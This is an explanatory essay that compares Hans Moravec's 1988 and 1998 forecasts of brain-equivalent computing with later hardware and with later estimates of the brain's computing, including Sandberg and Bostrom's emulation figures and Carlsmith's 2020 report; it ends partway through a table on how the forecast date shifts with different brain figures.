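# Hans Moravec's 1990s forecasts of brain-equivalent computing compared with the computers that followed

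## What Moravec forecast and how the curves were drawn

Hans Moravec is an Austrian-born roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. He worked on machines that see and steer themselves, and from the 1970s he argued that they performed badly mainly because their computers were far too slow. To measure the gap, he estimated how much computing a human brain does. He then plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought since 1900 and extended the line to find when as much computing as a brain does would become cheap. He published two main versions of the forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he raised his estimate of the brain's computing tenfold and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s.

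Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or storing a result in memory. Supercomputer rankings and makers of AI chips use a narrower measure, FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert one for one. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar, which on Moravec's curve means the MIPS that $1,000 buys. Doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so doubling every two years is nearly the same rate as a thousandfold rise in twenty years.

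### From the retina to the brain

The estimate grew out of a disagreement between Moravec and his doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was then trying to make a computer of about 1 MIPS see in stereo, and it could not do even that in real time.

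Vision also gave him a yardstick. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does more than register light. Its roughly 100 million neurons pick out edges and movement, and they send the results to the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs do a comparable job, and Moravec knew from experience what it cost them: about 100 instructions for each detection. So Moravec multiplied:

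1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times that of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second.

The 1998 target is for a machine that does the brain's work by its own means, and it would not be enough to copy the brain cell by cell. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He envisioned very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together. This approach helped Moravec when a reader objected that the estimate ignored the machinery inside each cell. He could answer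 that he had started from the output of the whole retina, so the total already included any contribution from inside the cells.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weak step in the estimate. The 1998 paper describes a retina of less than a square centimetre and half a millimetre thick. That allows a volume of up to 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only 30,000 times as large as that. In *Rise of the Robots*, an essay for *Scientific American*, Moravec (1999) counted only the tenth of a millimetre that holds the processing circuits. He put its weight at 0.02 grams, found the brain 75,000 times heavier, and rounded the result up to the same 100 million MIPS. A factor of three matters little here, but it shows how rough the numbers are.

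The first published figure, the 1988 target, was lower. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, restated it from *Mind Children*, giving a billion operations per second for the retina, about the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer, and 10 trillion (10^13) for the brain, or ten thousand Crays. Both versions used the same estimate for the retina but scaled it up to the brain differently. By his 2004 account, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons in the 1980s but switched to volume in the 1990s, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

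Counting neurons gives 10^13 operations per second only if the brain has a trillion neurons, 10,000 times as many as the retina. A trillion was the top of the range in use. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle allowed between 10 billion and a trillion neurons, which makes the brain equivalent to between 100 and 10,000 retinas. With the figure of 100 billion neurons from Moravec's own 1998 paper, the brain is equivalent to 1,000 retinas, or 10^12 operations per second. The choice between counting neurons and measuring volume can therefore change the estimate a hundredfold, even when the facts about the brain stay the same.

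Moravec defended scaling by volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange the journal printed with his paper. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same material and energy. It should therefore get the most computation it can from each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes, and one neuron with ten thousand synapses (the junctions between neurons) might do the work of fifty small ones. He admitted that the retina is not typical of the brain and that the error could run either way. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision matters so much for survival that evolution may have packed it unusually tightly, which would make the brain figure too high. But the rest of the brain, free of those constraints, may have evolved better solutions, which would make the figure too low.

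One reviewer, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, argued from neuron numbers that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But he estimated that the brain was equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas, which would make Moravec's figure too large. His second argument did support a higher figure. Sandberg supposed that the brain has 100 million columns of cortical cells, each linked to 1% of the others, and that each link carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this makes 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times the 1998 target. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor measure of computation, since the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful work.

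Moravec also checked his retina calculation against chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, examining 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed some 3 million MIPS to match that rate. Deep Blue's speed on tasks other than chess was only about 1,000 MIPS. Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of the 100 million that Moravec had estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to a task as strange as chess, and he took the near-even match as support for the retina calculation.

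This is weak support, because nobody had measured the 1/30. It came from dividing one estimate by the other. Against the 1988 target the share would have been about 1/3, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, it would have been 1/300. It is hard to see how a sceptic could have ruled out any of these. Kasparov also did not examine 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, so the match compared two ways of playing chess as well as two amounts of computing. The chess record is, however, evidence against McCarthy's side of the old quarrel, because over forty years the machines rose from beginner to champion with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore.

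### Why $1,000

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS. They cost tens of millions of dollars, and he did not expect anyone to use one to imitate a single human when people were plentiful and physicists were waiting to use the machines. He wrote that humanlike computers would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, "say when their 'brains' cost ...". He expected big computers to do the learning and cheap ones to run copies of the result, but the date that mattered to him was when cheap machines would be good enough.

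The history of his own field led him in the same direction. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) traced the computers that AI researchers used: $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. Their speed stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets per machine shrank as fast as computing grew cheaper. By 1990, a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000 and there was no reason to buy anything smaller, so researchers got faster computers as prices continued to fall.

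The price thus reflects an assumption about who will pay, as reviewers noticed. David Villa thought $20 million would be well spent if it proved that human-level machine intelligence was possible, especially if another $10 or $20 million might take the machine beyond that level. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody with that much money saw the need. He said he preferred to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

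The economist Hanson asked why, if computing power sets the pace of AI, the field should not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model. He assumed that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. The workstations then reach the target in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of the researchers gives the others eight times the computing, so they have the hardware they need in year 17. Ten people, each with a $10 million-a-year supercomputer, would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that they could do enough trial and error to use it. Whatever the starting budget, spending a hundred times as much per machine brings the date forward by six or seven years if computing per dollar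 doubles yearly, and by ten if it doubles every 18 months.

Hanson's second objection concerned Moravec's examples of progress in step with computer speed, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen others that they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had. Hanson questioned why faster machines should help with those. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, but he still thought that computing power was the main limit on progress under the conditions of the time. As evidence he offered the robots around him, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s and were driving across the country by 1998. This evidence comes from the subjects where his case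 was strongest, so it leaves Hanson's question about the others open. That question affects Moravec's step from hardware to intelligence, but not the hardware forecast itself.

### The curve

The other half of the forecast is a graph in Moravec (1998), *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, which plots MIPS per $1,000 of computer for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators. The vertical scale is logarithmic, with each major division representing a factor of 1,000, so growth at a steady percentage rate would appear as a straight line. Moravec's points bend upward because the doubling time had been shrinking.

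Between 1900 and 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators raised computing speed per dollar about a thousandfold over hand calculation, or one doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980 it rose a millionfold, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

Such different machines are hard to compare on one scale. Sandberg complained that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec answered that for recent machines he converted the scores of several standard test suites, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size is one doubling, which hardly shows on a graph that spans so many factors of a thousand. A more serious worry is that the steepest stretch of the curve, the 12-month doubling, is also the shortest. It rested on a few years of data at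 the right-hand edge, and students in a New York University class on computer design had collected the points for 1987 to 1994. It was a matter of judgement whether those few years or the decades before them were the better guide to the next thirty years.

Moravec thought the pace would last and might quicken. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, experienced engineers had published many warnings that the end was near, but progress then sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, because details were approaching 0.1 micrometres, electrons would soon leak through such small transistors, and a new chip factory cost a billion dollars. Moravec read the factory prices as a sign of fierce competition in a huge market, and he thought that devices which exploit the wave behaviour of electrons would take over when ordinary transistors failed. One false alarm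 is weak grounds for dismissing the next, but Moravec also argued that the industry pays for solutions once it needs them. Nor did his case depend entirely on exotic devices, since he wrote that existing techniques could sustain progress for another decade.

### From the curve to a date

In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. The target Moravec set in 1998, 100 million MIPS, is 26.6 doublings above that level, and his 1988 target, 10 million MIPS, is 23.3 doublings above it. The forecast date depends on how long each doubling takes.

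| Doubling time | $1,000 buys the 1988 target (10^13 per second) | $1,000 buys the 1998 target (10^14 per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2013 | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2030 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2043 |

Moravec wrote that "at the present rate" suitable computers would appear in the 2020s, but the table shows that the present rate he gave, a doubling every 12 months, leads to 2017. His published dates correspond to an average doubling time of about 13 to 18 months from 1990 on, so they allowed for slower growth than the rate he gave, whether or not he intended that.

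Moravec's forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Critics who attacked the retina calculation behind that estimate were challenging the least certain number in the argument, but changing it moves the date less. If the brain needs ten times more computing than Moravec thought, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each. Sandberg's estimate, a hundred times higher, delays it by ten years. Keeping Moravec's brain estimate but lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 24 delays it by more than 26 years.

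Moravec gave enough dates and prices for others to check his forecasts. *Mind Children* forecasts that, if computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the brain's 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The price of that speed would therefore fall by a factor of 10,000 in about twenty years, halving every 18 months. The 1998 paper, which the journal received in December 1997, adds three statements.

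| Published | Speed | Machine and price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | supercomputer, $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | personal computer, $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1998 | more than 10^14 instructions per second | largest supercomputers, tens of millions of dollars | a decade on, about 2007 |
| 1998 | more than 100,000 MIPS (10^11 instructions per second) | one chip with several processors | within a decade, about 2007 |
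| 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | home computer, about $1,000 | before 2030 |

All five concern hardware. Moravec gave other dates for the robots themselves, and the 1988 references to "human equivalence" make the two easy to confuse. In the caption to the curve he said only that the pace would make humanlike robots possible before the middle of the 21st century, a good deal later than the 2020s.

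The forecast should be tested as Moravec worded it in his 1988 book, with the $1,000 price in the second row. The essayist Gwern also gives about $1,000 in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026). In 2004, however, Moravec recalled having predicted 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. At that price, the forecast would require a tenth of the computing power per dollar and could be met about five years earlier, assuming an 18-month doubling time.

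### How the forecast moved

Moravec had made forecasts before the 1988 version. By his account, he began by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about a trillion (10^12) operations per second. In 1974 he thought that, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, a million of Intel's new single-chip computers wired together might supply this in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s no such programme was in sight, and he was hoping for a supercomputer in about twenty years if AI got the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too and turned to the price of ordinary computers.

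Between 1974 and 1998, the brain figure rose a hundredfold, while the expected buyer changed from a government to a household. The date for the $1,000 machine hardly moved between the two main versions. The tenfold higher target should have delayed it by five years or more, but data from the 1990s made the curve steeper, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. This owed as much to luck as to method, since Moravec raised the target and redrew the curve for different reasons.

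After 1998 Moravec kept the same target, but his estimate of the time needed to reach it varied from text to text. In *Rise of the Robots* he described a typical personal computer of 1999 as a million times less powerful than the brain and allowed "30 or 40 years" to close the gap. Yet he wrote in the same essay that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, a rate that would close the gap in about 20 years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, from December 2000, he described the same gap and allowed two or three decades. When *Scientific American* republished an updated *Rise of the Robots* in 2009, the figure was 20 or 30 years. Counted from the year of each text, these periods end in 2029 to 2039, 2020 to 2030, and 2029 to 2039 again. Nearly all of the last range falls after the "before 2030" of the 1998 paper.

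He then said little in public until April 2026, when, aged 77 and retired, he let a journalist visit him. According to a Chinese retelling of the interview, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he thought that AI was broadly following the course he had forecast and would not take much longer. He also admitted that he had been surprised, because he had expected programmers to build advanced AI out of modules they designed for particular abilities, and had not taken seriously the neural networks (programs that develop their abilities from data) that Geoffrey Hinton was working on down the same corridor in the 1980s.

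Two other writers made similar forecasts in the late 1990s but used different estimates of the brain's computing power. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound and about 10^17, the rate needed to simulate every neuron separately, as an upper bound. He expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16, or 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. A target 200 times higher should take seven or eight more doublings to reach, yet in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* Kurzweil (1999) expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, no later than Moravec did. He made up the difference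 by starting from special-purpose neural hardware, which by his account handled such connections about a thousand times faster than a conventional personal computer running the same network in software.

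## The brain figure in today's units, and later estimates of the brain

Moravec set his target at 100 million MIPS, which measures instructions per second. Comparing it with a modern machine rated in FLOP/s requires deciding how many FLOPs to count per instruction. Later estimates of the brain's computing, made by other methods, range from a hundredth of Moravec's figure to many billions of times as much, mostly because researchers disagree about what the computer is supposed to reproduce.

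### Instructions and FLOPs

Besides doing arithmetic, a program that finds edges in an image fetches the brightness of each pixel from memory, tracks its position in the image, tests the result and stores it. Each of these steps takes at least one instruction, and fetching and storing involve no FLOPs. Many early computers also needed several instructions to complete a single FLOP. In newer hardware, one instruction can start many FLOPs at once, which accounts for much of the speed of AI chips.

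Sandberg, who had reviewed Moravec's paper in 1998, and Bostrom looked for a typical ratio in their 2008 roadmap for copying brains into software, which they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took computers that had both ratings and fitted a curve. Katja Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, applied it to Moravec's estimate. With both speeds in millions per second, the formula is:

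MFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

For 100 million MIPS, this formula gives 2.3 × (10^8)^0.89, or about 30 million MFLOP/s, which is 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The roadmap prints FLOP/s on the left-hand side, which Grace took to be a mistake. Grace must be right, because otherwise Moravec's brain figure would equal only 30 million FLOP/s, which cost about $13 in 2007 by the roadmap's own price formula.

The fit is loose, and the constant varies at least a hundredfold from one computer to another. With the same constant, an exponent of 0.8, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered a safe assumption, would give 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and an exponent of 1, close to the more reliable of their fits to five-year periods, would give 2 × 10^14. In a small sample, cheap machines, the kind Moravec's forecast is about, delivered more FLOPs per instruction than expensive ones. Applying the formula to the brain also requires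 a long extrapolation. At the 2007 price of about $1 per MIPS, a computer of 100 million MIPS would have cost $100 million.

The simpler reading counts one FLOP for each instruction and gives 10^14 FLOP/s. That is well within the scatter around 3 × 10^13, and it makes the target harder to reach. The comparisons from here on therefore use 10^14 FLOP/s for the 1998 target (3 × 10^13 by the formula) and 10^13 FLOP/s for the 1988 target (4 × 10^12 by the formula). Grace thought a rough equivalence between the two units was precise enough, since even a tenfold error amounted to only about four years of progress at the rate estimated by Grace's research group, AI Impacts.

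A FLOP/s rating can still overstate what a modern chip can do. A GPU reaches its rated speed only on work that applies the same operation to many numbers at once, such as edge detection or running a neural network. A program in which each step depends on the result of the last would run far below that speed on the same chip. If much of what the brain does is sequential in this way, a GPU rated at 10^14 FLOP/s falls short of the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind.

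### Precision, speed, price and inflation

A chip can do more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, corrects for this by multiplying the operations per second by the number of bits. On that measure, 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second score the same as 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which suit long physical simulations where rounding errors accumulate. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and going from 64 bits to 16 allows four times as many operations for the same score. The lower precision seems a fair basis for comparison with Moravec's retina calculation, because digital cameras commonly record each pixel's brightness in 8 bits.

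Peak speed is what a chip would reach if its arithmetic circuits never had to wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI uses peak speeds and warns that results on a real task can differ substantially. The supercomputer rankings use a sustained speed, which operators measure by solving a large system of equations on the machine. Moravec's MIPS ratings for recent machines came from test programs, so sustained speed is the closer match to his figures. A chip that sustains half its peak speed is one doubling further from the target than its specification suggests.

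Moravec also priced whole computers, while Epoch AI prices only the card or module that carries the chip. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay. Both choices make computing look cheaper than it would be for someone spending $1,000 on a complete computer.

Inflation works in the opposite direction. The US consumer price index averaged 160.5 in 1997 and stood at about 324 at the end of 2025, so $1,000 of 1997 had become:

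$1,000 × 324 / 160.5 ≈ $2,020

Adjusted for inflation, the $1,000 in Moravec's 1990s forecast is worth about $2,000 today, which buys twice as much computing as $1,000 does now. For the 1988 forecast, the equivalent is about $2,700. Inflation makes little difference over a few years. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 45% a year before adjusting for inflation and 49% after, so it doubled every 1.9 or 1.7 years, respectively.

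The comparisons below use sustained 64-bit speeds for supercomputers and peak speeds, usually at 16 bits, for AI chips. Prices are for whole computers and are not adjusted for inflation, except where only a chip price or an inflation-adjusted figure is available. Moravec's $1,000 is also unadjusted and is equivalent to $2,000 today.

### Function or cells

Simulating a brain can take vastly more computing than matching what it does, because a simulation has to follow the brain's cells, including details that may make no difference to what the brain achieves. A computer that only has to match the brain's results can use any program that produces them.

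Moravec meant the first. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) based his figure on programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons, and he used genome sizes to argue that such shortcuts exist. An insect's genome holds a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to do the same for 100 billion neurons. Moravec concluded that the brain consists largely of regular structures, which learning trims into shape. A programmer has some hope of replacing a regular structure with something simpler.

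Sandberg and Bostrom studied the second job, scanning a brain and running a faithful copy of it. For each level of detail, they estimated how many things a program would have to keep track of, how many FLOPs each update would take, and how many updates it would need per second.

| What the program tracks | Size of the model | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
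| Single neurons and their impulses | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^15 parts | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Chemistry of each part of a neuron | 10^16 parts, 100 substances in each | 10,000 | 10^25 |

Their list continues down to the random behaviour of single molecules, at 10^43 FLOP/s. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to expect that a copy would need a level of detail somewhere between single neurons and cell chemistry, which gives a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The figure of 10^18 for single neurons looks like a slip, since 10^15 connections, each using 10 FLOPs per update and updated 1,000 times a second, come to 10^19.

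Sandberg and Bostrom's calculation for groups of neurons closely resembles Moravec's, and they classed his estimate at this level. A hundred million groups in a brain of 100 billion neurons gives a thousand neurons per group, the size he had chosen. They allowed each group 10 million operations a second and he allowed 1 million, so their total is ten times his, which is close for two such rough calculations. The figures from 10^18 upward would count against Moravec's estimate only if no program could do the brain's work without simulating its individual cells, and nobody has shown that.

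The high figures look realistic for actual simulation. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a model of 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, using a nominal 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. One second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds to simulate. Running in real time would have taken about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse. At that rate, 10^15 synapses would need 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the table's figure for electrical detail. A year later another group simulated 8 million much simpler neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, on 4,096 Blue Gene processors. That model had more synapses in total but ran only ten times slower than real time. Part of the difference came from better programming and from neurons that seldom fired, but the comparison gives an idea of how much computing biological detail requires.

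### Carlsmith's four methods

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the most thorough estimate, of those discussed here, of the computing needed for the brain's function. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task a brain can, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough to build a second one, though a better design might need far fewer.

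Carlsmith's main method is to count signals. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 impulses a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allowed 1 FLOP for each signal in the simplest models and 100 in more elaborate ones that also cover learning, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modeling when each neuron fires takes between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron in the models he considered. For 100 billion neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also considered other ways brain cells affect one another, including hormone-like chemicals and the electric fields around neurons, and judged that they would add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

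Much of the gap between Moravec's estimate and the synapse-based estimates made before Carlsmith comes from the assumed firing rate. In 1999 Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second at each connection and got 2 × 10^16 a second for the brain. With one signal a second, the same calculation gives 10^14, which is Moravec's figure. Sandberg, objecting in 1998, put the brain at 10^16 instructions per second by assuming 100 signals a second on every connection. That estimate also falls to 10^14 at one signal a second. Carlsmith thought an average of 10 signals a second was possible but strongly doubted 100.

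In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil settled on 10^16 calculations per second as enough to match human intelligence by reproducing the brain's function. He got lower estimates for the whole brain by scaling up from particular parts of it, with 10^14 based on a program that located sounds and 10^15 based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. He allowed up to 10^19 for a copy faithful enough to preserve someone's personality, assuming 1,000 calculations for every signal across a synapse. Like Moravec, he thought that imitating the brain's function would take much less computing than copying a particular brain.

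Carlsmith's range assumes that a synapse requires computation only when a signal arrives. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond, even the idle ones, needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even if each update is simple. Sandberg and Bostrom counted that way for single neurons, so their figure is much higher. A program can in principle skip idle synapses, but ordinary AI chips do this poorly, so a real machine might need a higher rating than Carlsmith's count implies.

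There is also reason to think that counting synapses gives too high a figure. Carlsmith tried the same approach on a chip whose speed he knew, Nvidia's V100 GPU, which has 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 does about 10^14, so this estimate would be too high by a factor of 200,000. Synapses differ from transistors, and nobody knows whether counting them overestimates the brain's computing by a similar factor. But neurons are noisy, and the brain often uses many of them to represent one quantity. Experiments suggest that about ten independent variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

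Carlsmith's second method is the one Moravec used, which is to find a program that does the job of some part of the brain and then scale up. Besides the retina, Carlsmith tried the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, performs about as well as a person on a standard test. At ten pictures a second, it uses 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain depends on what share of the visual cortex does the same job and how much larger the network would have to be to match human sight outside the test, both of which are hard to determine. Carlsmith's estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he admitted that he had more or less made up some of the inputs.

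The engineer Eric Drexler applied the same idea to speech recognition and translation. He supposed that recognising speech takes at least 0.1% of the brain and translation about 1%. Given the computing that programs of the time used, those shares implied only 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Drexler concluded in 2018 that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. These results are only as reliable as his guesses about shares of the brain, and the programs did not understand speech or text as a person would.

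Carlsmith's other two methods are less direct. One is based on the energy needed to erase information. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough to match the brain. This is not a strict ceiling, because computation without erasure is possible in theory. But a single nerve impulse uses more than a billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain comes close to the limit.

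The remaining method compares how fast brains and computers move information. By one rough estimate, a V100 moves data at least as fast as the brain, which would suggest that the brain computes no faster than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts instead took the usual ratio of communication to computing in supercomputers, applied it to the brain, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate closely and gave them little weight.

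Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and put the chance that they require more than 10^21 at less than 10%. His central figure is ten times Moravec's 1998 target, which lies inside Carlsmith's main range. Carlsmith was not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. His estimate covers only running a finished program, and training a neural network takes far more computing than using it once.

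### Whether the retina figure is too low

The strongest evidence against Moravec's estimate concerns the retina. He allowed 1,000 instructions a second for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve, enough to detect edges and movement. Neuroscientists have since described many other things the retina does. It anticipates the position of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to come, adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and helps suppress the blur when the eye jumps.

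Programs that imitate the retina's output closely need far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to predict how cells in a salamander's retina respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, while the retina's own responses correlated at 0.8 from one trial to the next. Carlsmith estimated that the network needs about 10 million FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a human retina with a million output cells. He got 10^14 from a network that Eleanor Batty and colleagues had trained on primate retinas in 2017. Moravec's figure for the whole retina was 10^9. Multiplying the newer figures by Moravec's factor of 100,000 gives 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP/s for the brain.

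Cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, may be even harder to imitate. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron with a neural network, and needed seven layers to do it. Running that network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell, or 2 × 10^21 for 100 billion cells. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model, a single hidden layer was enough, so those receptors seem to account for much of the computation. The cortex also has denser connections and more feedback than the retina, and it probably changes more as it learns.

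The main reply is that Moravec estimated the computing for a different job. These networks must predict when a cell will fire, whereas a robot only needs to detect edges and movement. Predicting a system's behaviour can also take far more computing than the system could supply. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do a supercomputer's work. To settle part of the question, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. If the neuron learned to do this, Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second for a neuron would look much too small.

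The estimate of computation per retinal cell also depends heavily on how many cells are assumed to share the salamander network's first stage, which does nearly all of the computation. Dividing the total among the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment gives about 2 billion FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith divides it among 2,500 cells to get 10 million. Nobody has built a version for a whole retina, which would show which figure is more accurate. It also had not been established that the networks needed to be so large, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that a smaller one might be enough.

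EfficientNet-B2 gives a better idea of how much computation vision requires. It recognises what is in colour pictures more than 200 pixels wide and high, using 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network needs twice as much to predict the signals from a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. A program that recognises a dog has to detect edges, so edge detection in the retina cannot require as much computation as the retina networks suggest. One of Carlsmith's experts, Barak Pearlmutter, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, and Carlsmith found it surprising that the retina's other functions would require at least 10,000 times as much computation.

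Moravec's scaling factor, on the other hand, may be too high. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's measurements, in which the retina covers 2,500 square millimetres and is 0.16 millimetres thick on average. Its volume is then 0.4 cubic centimetres, at least eight times the volume in Moravec's description. That makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and it also uses about 4,000 times as much energy. With this factor, Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Scaling by the number of synapses instead gives 10^14 to 10^15, and the full range across the scaling methods Carlsmith tried with Moravec's retina figure is 10^12 to 10^15.

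Moravec's errors may partly cancel. If the retina's full job takes ten times the computing he allowed, and the brain is 4,000 times as large as the retina, the result is 4 × 10^13, close to his original estimate. Carlsmith treated the retina networks as weak evidence for a requirement above 10^17, which seems about right because they make a much higher figure possible but not likely.

### What a different brain figure does to the date

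A brain figure ten times higher would take 3.3 more doublings to reach. That is 5.6 years at Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, or 8.3 years at a doubling time of 2.5 years. The same calculation works for any other brain figure, as long as growth stays steady.

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Where it comes from | Doublings beyond 10^14 | Delay at 1.7 years each | Delay at 2.5 years each |
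|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | Moravec, by the MIPS formula | −1.7 | −2.9 years | −4.3 years |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 3.3 | 5.6 years | 8.3 years |
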